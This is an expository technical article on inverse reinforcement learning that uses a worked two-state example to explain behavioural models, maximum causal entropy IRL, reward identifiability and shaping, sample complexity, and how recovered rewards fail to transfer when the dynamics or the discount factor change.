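# Open problems in inverse reinforcement learning: identifiability, evaluation and scaling

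## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each step the agent takes, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. In IRL, the behaviour is given, such as a person driving across a city or an animal foraging in a field, and the task is to find a reward function that accounts for it.

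One reason to infer a reward from behaviour is that many tasks are easier to do than to score. Even pushing a peg into a hole takes a fairly involved reward function if the robot has only camera images, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Driving, the example Abbeel and Ng (2004) chose in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is even harder to score because a good driver trades speed against safety and comfort in proportions that nobody has written down. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, described in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a team at Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. It is harder to establish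 whether a function fitted this way captures what the drivers care about, and much of what remains unsettled in the field concerns this question.

Three disciplines arrived at the problem separately. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 for which costs a given linear controller would be optimal. In economics, John Rust worked out in 1987 what a bus company's decisions about replacing engines implied about the costs its maintenance manager had in mind. His paper started a line of work that economists call dynamic discrete choice. In machine learning, Stuart Russell posed the problem under its present name in a 1998 conference paper. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) then characterised all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal and derived three algorithms for finding one.

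### States, actions and values

Nearly all of this work models the world as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s and moves to a next state s′. The transition dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. Many papers use a shorter form, R(s, a), which averages the reward over the possible next states. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that the two forms are interchangeable only as long as the transition dynamics stay the same.

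The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as γ². A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An IRL method takes as input the policy or a sample of actions from it.

A world with two states, A and B, gives a numerical example of these definitions. The two actions, "stay" and "move", always work, and the discount factor is 0.5. The demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour the method observes, has a true reward of 1 for each step spent in B and 0 for each step spent in A.

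The value V(s) of a state s is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts there and acts as well as possible. An agent in B should stay forever, so V(B) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. An agent in A should move to B. It gets no reward on the present step, and B's value is discounted by half, so V(A) = 0.5 × 2 = 1. The Q-value of an action a in state s is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

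Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

V(s) is the largest Q-value in s. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

| State | Action | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | move | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0 |
| A | stay | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | stay | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0 |
| B | move | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | −0.5 |

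The wrong action costs 0.5 in either state. That is the price of missing one step in B, one step from now.

### Three models of the demonstrator

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the demonstrator calculated its behaviour from the reward. This assumption, called the behavioural model, maps rewards to policies, and an IRL method tries to invert it. Most methods rely on one of three models.

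In the oldest model of the demonstrator, from Ng and Russell, the demonstrator is optimal and only takes actions whose advantage is zero. In the two-state world, such a demonstrator always moves out of A and stays in B. A single mistake either refutes the model or has to be interpreted as indifference between actions. People often make mistakes, so later work mostly uses models that allow for them.

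A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action some of the time, and takes it with a probability that grows exponentially with its Q-value:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / ∑ exp(βQ(s, a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′

The inverse temperature β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimal one. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in Q-value, so in the two-state world the chance of the right action is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5β)) in both states. That is about 62% at β = 1 and above 99% at β = 10. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, uses this model and returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one.

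The third model is maximum causal entropy (MCE). Here the demonstrator's goal itself includes some randomness. The demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in its actions:

expected value of ∑ γᵗ [ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(· | sₜ)) ]

H is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight α says how much the bonus is worth. The policy that maximises this sum again has an exponential form, but with "soft" values that already include the future bonuses:

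π(a | s) = exp(Qsoft(s, a)/α) / ∑ exp(Qsoft(s, a′)/α)

Qsoft(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γVsoft(s′) ]

Vsoft(s) = α log ∑ exp(Qsoft(s, a′)/α)

The last line replaces the maximum over actions with a smoothed maximum, which is always a little higher than the real one.

With α = 1, the soft values of A and B are 1.95 and 2.95, against ordinary values of 1 and 2. The bonus adds the same 0.95 to both states because both offer the same two destinations, so the MCE demonstrator also acts correctly about 62% of the time. This agreement with the Boltzmann model is specific to the example. If "move" were unavailable in B, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in A would still move 62% of the time. An MCE demonstrator would move only 55% of the time, because B would be less attractive without a choice to randomise over.

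The model assumes that the demonstrator values randomness for its own sake. Skalse and Abate defend it as a rough picture of limited rationality. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes does well to avoid plans that one mistake would ruin, just as a traveller might take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections. Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, see no clear reason why individuals should care about the entropy of their policy. In the econometric account, each action carries a momentary payoff that only the demonstrator can see. The demonstrator always picks the best action given these payoffs, so the choices look random to an observer even though the demonstrator never randomises.

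Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two accounts produce exactly the same choice probabilities when the private payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with unit scale and mean zero, and the MCE agent has α = 1. No record of states and actions can then separate the accounts, but they explain the behaviour differently. In the two-state world, the MCE account says the demonstrator gives up some reward on 38% of steps for the sake of variety, while the econometric account says those steps were the best choices at the time, given private payoffs that nobody recorded.

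### Maximum entropy IRL, step by step

Brian Ziebart and colleagues published the first version of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MCE IRL) in 2008 and tested it on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Gleave and Toyer described MCE IRL in 2022 as the most popular formulation of the problem, and researchers continue to extend it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for instance, applies it to very large populations of interacting agents.

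The method describes each step by a list of known features φ(s, a), measurable properties such as the speed of a car or whether the agent is in B. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where θ is the list of unknown weights. A feature's count is its discounted sum along a sequence of steps.

Many policies would reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts. The maximum entropy principle, which comes from statistical physics, selects the most random of these, since choosing a less random one would mean assuming something the data do not support. Solving this constrained problem produces the MCE policy above, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints. Each weight is the reward per unit of a feature needed for an agent that is also rewarded for randomness to collect as much of that feature as the demonstrator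 did.

Ziebart's 2008 version measured the entropy of whole trajectories, including the randomness that comes from luck. When outcomes are uncertain, it can wrongly predict that demonstrators will gamble. If the prize at the end of a risky shortcut is big enough, the model can make taking it arbitrarily likely, however poor the odds. Causal entropy, introduced in 2010, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The two versions agree when every action has a certain outcome, as in the two-state world.

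The procedure itself is a loop.

1. Guess the weights. Zero will do.
2. Solve for the MCE policy under the current weights. Starting at the last step and working backwards, compute Vsoft and Qsoft for every state and read off the action probabilities. If there is no last step, repeat the update until the numbers stop changing.
3. Run this policy forward through the transition dynamics and work out the feature counts it collects on average.
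4. Subtract these from the demonstrator's average counts.
5. Change each weight in proportion to its difference, so that the new θ is the old θ + step size × (demonstrator's counts − policy's counts). Go back to step 2, and stop once the counts agree.

If the demonstrator collects more of some feature than the current policy does, the weight on that feature is too low, and step 5 raises it. Step 2, the inner loop, is a complete planning problem that the method has to solve again for every new guess, and it accounts for most of the computation in IRL.

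Searching for the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable under the MCE model leads to the same loop, because the slope of the log-probability is exactly the difference in step 4. Maximum entropy IRL is therefore also maximum likelihood estimation. In that form, the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum and can be, say, a neural network. The entropy argument no longer applies in that case, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

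In the two-state world, let the single feature be 1 in B and 0 in A. The demonstrator starts in A and follows the MCE model with α = 1 and a true weight of 1. The first step is in A, so it adds nothing to the feature count. On every later step the demonstrator is in B with probability 0.622, and the discounts on those steps (0.5, 0.25 and so on) add up to 1, so the demonstrator's feature count is also 0.622. Under a guessed weight θ, the probability of being in B on each later step is 1/(1 + exp(−θ/2)), which is also the policy's feature count. With a step size of 4, the loop runs as follows.

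| Round | Weight θ | Policy's feature count | Shortfall against 0.622 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.561 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.591 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.606 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.614 | 0.009 |

The weight settles at 1, which is the truth.

Inferring a reward is harder than this example suggests. The method was given α, the demonstrator's exact action probabilities, and the fact that only time in B could matter. Without that last restriction, many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the action probabilities have to be estimated from recorded steps, the inferred weight varies with the sample. A demonstrator whose true rate of heading for B is 62% might do so on 28 of 40 recorded steps, or 70%, and maximum likelihood would then give a weight of 1.69. A demonstrator who always heads for B has a feature count of 1, which an MCE agent cannot match with any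 finite weight, so the loop increases θ without end.

### Copying behaviour and learning what someone wants

Ng and Russell named two uses for IRL at the outset. One is apprenticeship, where a machine learns a skill by watching an expert. The other is finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising. Both uses rely on the same algorithms but place very different requirements on the inferred reward.

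For apprenticeship, the obvious alternative is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to map each state directly to the expert's action without inferring a reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) compare the two in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, using a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may have learned to turn right at a particular junction. Small errors then take the robot to junctions the expert never visited, where the policy has little information about what to do. A robot that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route from anywhere.

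An apprentice can match the expert's performance even if the reward it infers is wrong. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's true performance is the true weights multiplied by its feature counts, so two policies with equal counts earn equal reward whatever the true weights are. The textbook also gives an approximate version of this result, which originated with Abbeel and Ng. If the vector of true weights has length at most 1, a policy whose feature counts are within a distance ε of the expert's performs within ε of the expert. The guarantee requires that the features include everything that affects the true reward and that the apprentice works in the same environment as the expert.

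The second use has no such safety margin, because the reward itself is the result being sought. Economists have long used estimated preferences in this way. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues of the Danish car market, where taxes on new cars had been among the highest in the world for so long that the records held almost no variation in tax to learn from. The study estimated what car owners wanted from how they bought, kept and traded cars under the existing tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. It concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. That advice depends on the estimated preferences being right, because even a perfect copy of the owners' existing behaviour would not show how they would respond to different taxes.

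Skalse and Abate write mainly with this second use in mind, and say that for imitation it is not fundamentally important whether the inferred preferences match the demonstrator's real ones. The two-state world illustrates the difference. The weight inferred from the forty recorded steps was 1.69, but the true weight was 1. A machine that only has to do well in that world loses nothing by this error, since the best policy under either weight is to go to B and stay there. Now suppose the machine has to choose where the demonstrator should live, and there is a third place known to be worth 1.3 a step to the demonstrator. Using the inferred weight, the machine would pick B, even though the new place is better under the true weight.

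## Which rewards the same behaviour cannot tell apart

The weight of 1.69 in the last example was wrong because forty steps are a small sample, and more steps would have corrected it. Other errors remain however long the observer watches. With unlimited data from one environment, an observer would know the demonstrator's policy exactly. But even if the observer also knew the transition dynamics, the discount factor and the right behavioural model, several reward functions could still produce that policy. The identifiability problem is to describe all of them.

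Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat the behavioural model as a function f that turns a reward into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data can distinguish the rewards R₁ and R₂. All rewards that produce the same data therefore form a group, and an IRL method can at best find the group that contains the true reward.

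### Constant rewards and the feasible reward set

The oldest example is a constant reward. If an agent gets 0 whatever it does, every policy is optimal, including the one observed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called this abundance of possible explanations "degeneracy". They proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives. This rules out the constant reward, but the demonstrator's true reward is not guaranteed to be the one that gives the sharpest separation.

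Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a better algorithm would not help. An agent with a constant reward may do anything, so it may behave exactly like an agent that wants to be in B. An algorithm that always recognised the constant reward would then misjudge the agent that wants to be in B. Amin and Singh therefore do not require an algorithm to recognise constant rewards.

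The feasible reward set consists of all reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour under a given behavioural model. For an optimal demonstrator, these are the rewards under which no action has a positive advantage over the demonstrator's policy. If the reward depends only on the state, this condition is a list of linear inequalities that an observer can compute from the transition dynamics and the policy. In the two-state world, they reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A). The true reward, 1 in B and 0 in A, satisfies this inequality, but so do 1000 and 999, or −3 and −50. Constant rewards lie on the boundary, where R(B) = R(A).

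The set is larger when the reward can also depend on the action. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with an explicit recipe for it, which in a discounted problem reads:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V(s′)) − C(s, a)

Here V can be any function of the state. The penalty C(s, a) is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and any non-negative number for the others. Every such choice of V and C gives a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal. In the two-state world, the reward consists of four numbers, and there are four values to choose: V(A), V(B), the penalty for staying in A and the penalty for leaving B. The observed policy rules out some combinations of the four reward numbers but does not determine any of them.

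### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. With a potential of 0 on A and 2 on B, the two-state world looks like this:

| State | Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Q-value under the shaped reward | Advantage under either reward |
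|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A | move | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | stay | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | move | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Someone who enjoys being in B acts identically to someone who enjoys arriving in B, gets nothing out of being there and dislikes leaving. The true reward describes the first person, and the shaped reward describes the second.

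The proof takes a few lines. Follow any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up what shaping contributes along it:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, and the term left at the end shrinks to zero because γ is below 1, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Shaping therefore lowers every Q-value in a state s by Φ(s), whichever actions the agent takes. It also lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s) does not change. The soft values of the MCE model also fall by Φ(s), because shaping does not affect the bonus for randomness.

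Programmers often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent, but badly chosen ones can teach it the wrong behaviour. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that extra rewards derived from a potential preserve optimal policies. They also showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other change except scaling is guaranteed to do so. This theorem is a problem for IRL, because an observer cannot detect a change in reward that has no effect on behaviour.

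Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential. This is not true in tasks that end, because the final state must have a potential of zero. In those tasks, a bonus for every step can give the agent a reason to take longer to finish.

Successor redistribution is possible when the reward depends on the next state. It changes the rewards for the possible next states while keeping each action's expected reward the same. Suppose "move" from A reaches B only half the time. A reward of 0 either way has the same average as +10 for reaching B and −10 for failing, so an agent that maximises expected reward treats the two reward functions alike. Redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that never happen, such as ending up in B after staying in A.

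Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, changes the behaviour of a noisy demonstrator but not of an optimal one. If the reward in the two-state world doubles while α stays at 1, the MCE demonstrator heads for B 73% of the time instead of 62%. Halving α instead has the same effect, so an observer who does not know how noisy the demonstrator is cannot tell how strong its preferences are. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets α to 1 for this reason and measures rewards in the resulting units.

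An optimality-preserving transformation is any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state. To construct one, choose a new value Ψ(s) for each state, and then choose any rewards that satisfy

expected value of [ R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Shaping, redistribution and scaling all meet this condition, but so do much rougher changes. With Ψ at zero everywhere in the two-state world, the right actions get a reward of 0 and the wrong ones can get any negative numbers, such as −1 for staying in A and −10 for leaving B.

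### What each behavioural model determines

Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour and MCE behaviour both determine the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution when the noise level is known. For the Boltzmann model, this is because action probabilities encode advantages. The best action has an advantage of zero, so any other action's advantage is 1/β times the logarithm of its probability divided by the best action's probability. In the two-state world with β = 1, this gives log(0.378/0.622) = −0.5, as in the table. The observer can recover every advantage this way but learns nothing else about the reward.

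The argument for MCE behaviour is similar. The policy determines the soft Q-values in each state s up to an unknown constant B(s) added to all of them. If the soft Q-values of two rewards differ by B(s), then by definition the expected rewards differ by B(s) − γ × (expected B(s′)), which is potential shaping with the potential −B.

Both models also rule out a constant reward, because it would make the agent choose "stay" and "move" with equal probability, but the observer sees 62% and 38%.

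Optimal behaviour determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations, and only if the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time. The observer can then treat any action the demonstrator never takes as inferior. Without this assumption, untaken actions might be just as good as the others, so constant rewards also fit the behaviour.

Recordings of an optimal demonstrator may reveal even less, because they cover only the states it visits. A demonstrator that starts in B and stays there never shows what it would do in A. The rewards in A could then be almost anything, as long as they are too low to make leaving B worthwhile.

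For MCE behaviour, one member of the group is available without any calculation. Take the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities and use it as the reward:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

In the two-state world with α = 1, this gives −0.47 for heading to B or staying there and −0.97 for the wrong action in either state. We can check the fit by assuming a soft value of zero in every state, which makes the soft Q-values equal to the rewards. The soft value formula then gives α times the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is α log 1 = 0 and matches the assumption. The resulting policy is π itself. This works in any environment, for any policy that gives every action nonzero probability.

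The log-policy reward does not explain why the demonstrator behaves as it does. An agent with this reward is equally well off in every state, so it has no reason to plan, and it prefers the actions it usually takes. Yet its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a demonstrator who walks to B because B is pleasant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a related equivalence. If the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of some class of policies, maximum-entropy IRL gives the same answer as behaviour cloning, which fits a policy from that class directly to the data by maximum likelihood. Any knowledge of the demonstrator's goals beyond its habits has to come from restrictions on the reward.

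### Counting the missing numbers

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), give the complete family of rewards that fit an MCE policy. Choose any function v(s), and exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its soft value:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v(s′))

Setting v = 0 gives the log-policy reward, and setting v(A) = 1.95 and v(B) = 2.95 gives the true reward in the two-state world.

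The size of this freedom follows from counting. With n states and k actions, a reward R(s, a) consists of nk numbers. The observer knows k action probabilities in each state, but they add up to 1, so only k − 1 are independent. The policy therefore provides n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n of the reward's nk numbers undetermined, one per state. In the two-state world, the policy provides two numbers and the reward has four, so two remain undetermined.

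Economists reached this result earlier, in work on dynamic discrete choice that followed Rust. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published a similar characterisation in 2002, for demonstrators with private payoffs. Economists in that field usually respond by picking a reference action and fixing its reward in every state, typically at zero, which supplies exactly the n missing numbers.

The recovered reward depends heavily on which action the analyst fixes at zero. Fixing "stay" at zero in the two-state world gives rewards of 0, 1, 0 and −1, the shaped reward from the earlier table. Fixing "move" at zero gives −1/3 for staying in A, 1/3 for staying in B and 0 for moving. Both fit the behaviour perfectly, but both are wrong, because the true reward is 1 for either action in B. Van der Laan and colleagues note that knowledge of the subject can sometimes justify the choice, for instance when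 one action means leaving and receiving nothing.

### Why noisy data can reveal more

A policy is one of several sources of information about a reward. A person can also say which of two recorded sequences of steps is better, or give a whole sequence a total score. Skalse and colleagues order such sources by ambiguity. One source is no more ambiguous than another if it separates every pair of rewards that the other separates. Anything computed from a source is at least as ambiguous as the source. For example, action probabilities follow from Q-values, so they cannot reveal more about the reward than the Q-values do.

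| Source, with unlimited data | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of sequences of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Total reward of every complete sequence from a starting state | Shaping with zero potential in the starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Q-values | Successor redistribution |
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | Potential shaping and successor redistribution |
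| Optimal policy that takes every optimal action | All optimality-preserving transformations |
| Noiseless comparisons of sequences of any length | Positive scaling and rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of single-step rewards and leaves zero at zero |

The order is only partial. Q-values and total scores, for example, have different blind spots, so neither source is more informative than the other.

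Noisy comparisons are at the top of the table and noiseless ones at the bottom because the noise carries information about the size of the reward. In this noise model, a person chooses the better sequence more reliably when the difference in reward is larger. With β = 1, a person comparing a single step with no step prefers the step 73% of the time if its reward is 1 and 88% of the time if its reward is 2, so an observer can calculate the exact reward from the frequency. A person who never errs prefers the step every time in both cases, so the observer learns only that its reward is positive.

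Knowing only the order of the rewards is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. An even chance of 0 or 1.5 is worse than a sure 1, while an even chance of 0 or 10 is better. Someone who ranks the outcomes without error gives the same ranking in both cases, with the large prize first, the sure 1 second and zero last, so an observer who sees only the rankings cannot tell whether to take the bet.

This advantage of noise depends on its exact form. A person who picks the wrong sequence 10% of the time, whatever is at stake, reveals no more than a person who never errs. The observer also has to repeat the same comparison many times to measure how often the person picks each sequence. Noisy demonstrators beat optimal ones in the table for the same reason and with the same qualification. The qualification is serious because nobody has shown that people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula.

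### When the ambiguity does no harm

Being unable to tell rewards apart is harmless if they all lead to the same answer to the question at hand. This is true of the noisy models when the question is how to plan in the environment where the observer watched the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. Boltzmann-rational and MCE behaviour determine the reward up to the first two. If the noise level is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too, but this does not change the ranking of policies.

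The table shows how well this works in the two-state world. It gives the total discounted reward of three policies that start in A, under four reward functions that all make the first policy the best.

| Policy | True reward | Shaped reward | Log-policy reward | Penalties of 1 and 10 for wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B and stay | 1 | 1 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Switch at every step | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1.28 | −6.67 |
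| Never leave A | 0 | 0 | −1.95 | −2 |

The first three rewards rank the policies in the same order, with the same gaps between them. Van der Laan and colleagues prove this in general for the log-policy reward, so an analyst can estimate how much better one policy is than another without finding the true reward.

The last column shows what an observer may recover from an optimal demonstrator. The right policy is at the top, but the other two have swapped places. Skalse and Abate show that such reversals are possible in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. These reversals matter because reinforcement learning often fails to reach the best policy, and a machine guided by the last column would then choose never leaving A over switching back and forth.

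If the observer cannot assume that an optimal demonstrator takes every optimal action, the demonstrations do not even identify which actions are optimal. A constant reward then fits the data, and a machine that maximises it can do anything. Wrongly making the assumption is less serious. The observer may treat some optimal actions as suboptimal, but Skalse and colleagues point out that the observer will not treat any suboptimal action as optimal.

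Even under the noisy models, behaviour in the same environment cannot show whether the demonstrator is better off starting in A or B. Starting in B has a value of 2 under the true reward and 0 under the shaped reward, while starting in A has a value of 1 under both. The result of Cao and colleagues makes this a general problem, since any function of the state can serve as the value. Observers can learn which action a person prefers in a given situation but not which situation that person would rather be in, so an economist who wants to know who is worse off needs other information.

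All of these guarantees also assume that the behavioural model is right and that the transition dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

### What nobody has characterised yet

The theorems above describe the limit of unlimited data, and real data sets are finite. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) traces the first analysis of how much data it takes to estimate the feasible reward set to 2021. Metelli and colleagues later proved a lower bound for optimal demonstrators in tasks of fixed length. They allow the observer to query the demonstrator and the environment in any state. To get the set right to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, the number of queries has to grow at least in proportion to

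H³SA(log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

where H is the number of steps in the task, S the number of states and A the number of actions. "Within ε" means that every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most ε on any step, and vice versa. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the requirement by eight. Querying all states and actions equally often comes close to the bound, so in this setting the question is nearly settled. Few observers can query a person in any state they like, though.

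Metelli and colleagues also found that restricting the rewards can make the estimate unstable. Suppose the reward may depend only on the state, and the demonstrator has two actions. The first leads to state A with probability just above one half and otherwise to state B, while the second leads to either state with equal probability. If the demonstrator chooses the first action, an observer who knows these probabilities concludes that A is better, but one who estimates the first action's chance of reaching A as just below one half concludes that B is better. With rewards between −1 and 1, an arbitrarily small error in the estimated transition dynamics can shift the set of rewards consistent with the behaviour by a distance of at least 1.

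For MCE behaviour and rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This is consistent with the ambiguity because they measure error by how strongly each combination of weights affects the fit to the demonstrations, so a mistake that leaves behaviour unchanged counts as zero. There is still no general account of how much a data set of a given size reveals under each of the sources in the earlier table, and someone choosing between demonstrations and comparisons would need one.

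The results of Skalse and colleagues also cover only a single demonstrator who sees the complete state of a finite world. A driver who takes a slow road may like the scenery or may not know about the motorway. An observer who cannot see what the driver knows must infer both beliefs and rewards, and a characterisation would have to list the joint changes to beliefs and rewards that leave behaviour the same. With several agents, the best action for one depends on what the others do, and the same set of rewards can support more than one stable pattern of behaviour. The function f, from rewards to data, then has no single output, so a theory would first have to specify how the agents settle on one pattern.

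## Whether a recovered reward holds in a changed environment

Transfer means using a recovered reward in an environment other than the one in which the demonstrator acted. Engineers who learn a reward in simulation and use it on a real robot rely on transfer, because a simulator's dynamics never quite match those of the world. Rewards that produce identical behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another, and the observer cannot tell from the demonstrations which reward is right.

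### Rewiring the two-state world

Suppose the two actions in state A are swapped, so that "stay" now leads to B and "move" keeps the agent in A. B is unchanged, and each step there still earns a true reward of 1. An agent in A should now choose "stay", which is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Suppose an observer of the original world recovers the shaped reward: 0 for "stay" and 1 for "move" in A, and 0 for "stay" and −1 for "move" in B. In the rewired world, an agent in A with this reward presses "move" forever and never leaves A, because each press earns 1, for a discounted total of 2. Pressing "stay" gives 0 and leads to B, where the agent can earn at most 0 in total. The agent's true return is therefore 0, although it could have earned 1.

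The bonus for "move" represented the value of arriving in B, but the observer attached it to the action, so it remained when the action stopped leading to B. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about state-action rewards in general: once the dynamics change, the old shaping terms no longer have the form that leaves behaviour unchanged.

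This matters for economists who fix the reward of a reference action at zero. Fixing "stay" at zero gives exactly the shaped reward above, and so leads to the wrong prediction. Fixing "move" at zero produces an agent that is indifferent between the two buttons in the rewired A. Kang's lecture note describes the reference action as a normalisation and not a restriction, which is fair as long as the environment stays the same. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" because a wrong choice can mispredict behaviour elsewhere, as happens in the rewired world.

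Whether this failure occurs depends on how the observer writes the reward. The original shaping formula attaches the bonus to the step from A to B, whichever button causes it. An agent with a reward in that form would correctly press "stay" in the rewired world and collect the bonus. The cancellation that makes shaping harmless works along any path, regardless of its probability, so shaping written on state, action and next state remains harmless under any change of dynamics if the discount factor is fixed. But the observer cannot infer this form from behaviour alone. Nobody in the original world reached B by pressing "stay" in A, so the demonstrations do not constrain the reward for that transition.

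### Changing the discount factor

Even the safer form fails if the discount factor changes. Suppose the dynamics stay the same and the observer has recovered a reward shaped at a discount of 0.5, with a potential of 0 on A and 10 on B. The agent that will use this reward is more patient, with a discount of 0.9.

| State | Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Q-value at 0.5 | Q-value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
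| A | stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | move | 0 | 5 | 1 | −3.1 |
| B | stay | 1 | −4 | −8 | −12.1 |
| B | move | 1 | −9 | −8.5 | −9 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent behaves correctly. At 0.9, it avoids B, even though a higher discount factor should make B more attractive. It stays in A if it starts there and leaves B at the first opportunity. Starting from A, its true return is 0, whereas going to B and staying there would have given a return of 9.

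To see why, write the new discount as γ + d and rearrange the shaped reward:

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ R(s, a, s′) + (γ + d)Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] − dΦ(s′)

The part in square brackets is ordinary shaping at the new discount, which does not affect behaviour. The remaining term is a hidden penalty of d times the potential of the next state. In the example, this penalty is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for every step that ends in B.

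The agent receives this penalty when it enters B or stays there, and one step later it collects the true reward of 1, which has a discounted value of γ + d. It therefore avoids B once dΦ(B) exceeds γ + d. Here the penalty is 4 and the discounted reward is 0.9, so the agent avoids B. If the discount rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, the agent avoids B when Φ(B) is above 0.51/0.01 = 51. When the discount falls, d is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus for entering states with a high potential.

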